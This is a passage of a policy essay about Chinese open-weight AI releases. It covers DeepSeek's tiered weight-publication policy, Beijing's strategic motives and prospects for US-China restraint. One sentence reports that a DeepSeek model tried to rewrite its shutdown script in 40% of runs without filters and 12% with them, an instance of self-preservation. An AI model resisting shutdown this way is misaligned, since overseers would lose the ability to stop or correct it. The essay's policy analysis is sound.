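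A size limit has another drawback for preventing misuse, because it exempts the small models that nobody can restrict after release and covers the large ones that cloud companies can still refuse to run.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy without fixed limits. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will approve hosting a model and publishing its weights separately, so a model may be safe enough to offer online but not to give away. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its own service, since those filters are not included with the weights.

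The filters make a considerable difference. Shortly before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and the leading closed models at the time, with separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

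| Result in a given area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest open model | Pass its ordinary safety tests |
| At least as strong as the best open model, weaker than the leading closed ones | Analyse the risk against its "red lines", reduce it, consider a phased release, and get approval from its ethics committee |
| At least as strong as the leading closed models | Also document a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

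K3 is a useful test of DeepSeek's rules, although it came from another company. Its cyber abilities lay between those of GLM-5.2 and the best American models, so it would probably have fallen into the middle row for cyberattacks. The committee could have delayed or approved it, and the policy sets no score that would have forced either decision.

Comparing models in this way solves some problems with fixed limits. The standard changes as the field does, and a small model that is unusually good at biology isn't exempt because of its size. But the comparison overlooks hardware when it assumes that a model weaker than one already public adds little danger. If a new model were slightly weaker than K3 but ran on a laptop, people could use nearly all of K3's abilities without needing a cloud company that might refuse them service. The comparison alone would still place that model in the least strict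 category.

The standard also depends on what other companies publish. If a rival released a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's candidate could move from the middle row to the top one without becoming any safer. Each company could then point to the others' releases to justify its own.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, law and product, and it may invite outside experts. The company has also promised to keep the people who evaluate models independent of those who release them. But it relies on expert judgement and has not committed to publishing the full safety analysis for its strongest models. Nobody outside the company can force it to follow the policy, and it could rewrite the policy when a competitor gets ahead. Still, a Chinese company has accepted in writing that some weights should stay private, and its government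 could make that a rule for all developers.

### What Beijing gains from open models

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that China's government could have stopped the releases it allowed. He infers that officials did not consider the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 unacceptable. Open models also benefit China by putting its technology into use around the world, attracting investors to its start-ups and undercutting American companies' prices. They suit laboratories with too few chips to serve every customer themselves.

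Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the release of Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's sale of telecoms equipment to developing countries on cheap state credit. She argues that countries adopting the models come to depend on the next release rather than on the weights they already have. Free models also lead users to paid products. Alibaba uses its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, and Moonshot's income from paid access to its models has reportedly tripled since K3 came out.

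Huawei's customers were much more firmly tied to their supplier than users of Chinese open-weight models are, as Sharma partly concedes. Replacing Chinese equipment in rural American networks has already cost almost $5 billion, whereas a ministry can retrain a different model within a few months. The models give Beijing influence only while they stay good and new ones keep coming. Beijing therefore has a strong reason to let companies publish models, but they don't have to be the best ones. A model a few months behind the frontier would still be free and good enough for most foreign businesses.

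Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones (cited in a later Reuters story, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, 2026).

If China tightens its controls, the most likely reason is fear of attacks on China itself. A criminal gang can use a Chinese model against a hospital in Shanghai as easily as against one in Ohio. Webster doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using AI models, because China already watches its internet so closely, but he thinks the cyber threat could eventually persuade them to tighten controls. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that China might decide, as the United States had with its own leading models, that some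 were too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

### Terms both governments could accept

Washington and Beijing have some channels for discussing this. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a line for reporting incidents, having earlier agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. When China's commerce ministry announced its draft rules, its spokesperson called on countries to work together against the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control over it.

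A narrow agreement not to publish models that fail a test for biological or cyber dangers would be easier to verify than most arms control agreements, because neither country could publish weights in secret. Outsiders can also do much of the testing, as the British and American institutes did with K3 without any treaty. Agreeing on the tests would be harder, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon contains information that neither government wants to share.

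The White House framework leaves out open models, so the United States would currently be asking China for restraint it does not require at home. Chinese officials could reasonably see a request to hold back K3's successor as an attempt to remove a cheaper competitor, which is how Antigua saw American gambling laws. The sanctions threats since July have not helped. A review that also covered American open models would be a small concession for Washington by comparison and would make the request more credible.

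#### Could the laboratories move?

BC.Game could leave Curaçao because an online casino needs little more than a licence, some servers and a payment firm. A frontier AI laboratory would find it harder to move, because it needs thousands of scarce chips, hundreds of specialised staff and a great deal of money, and few countries could offer all of these and would let it publish whatever it liked.

China can also make it hard for AI companies to leave. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. The registration duty introduced in October 2026 applies when the owner of a listed technology comes under foreign control, as would often happen when a company moves abroad.

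If China restricted the release of open models, developers already based in other countries could still publish them. Meta and Reflection AI in the United States and Mistral in France have the staff and money to publish large models. They are fewer and have mostly trailed the Chinese companies, so restrictions by China alone would probably widen the gap between open and closed models for some time. How long would depend on when the other developers caught up. If Beijing held back K3's successor and Meta published a comparable model a month later, the restriction would have delayed people who wanted to misuse such a model by a month.
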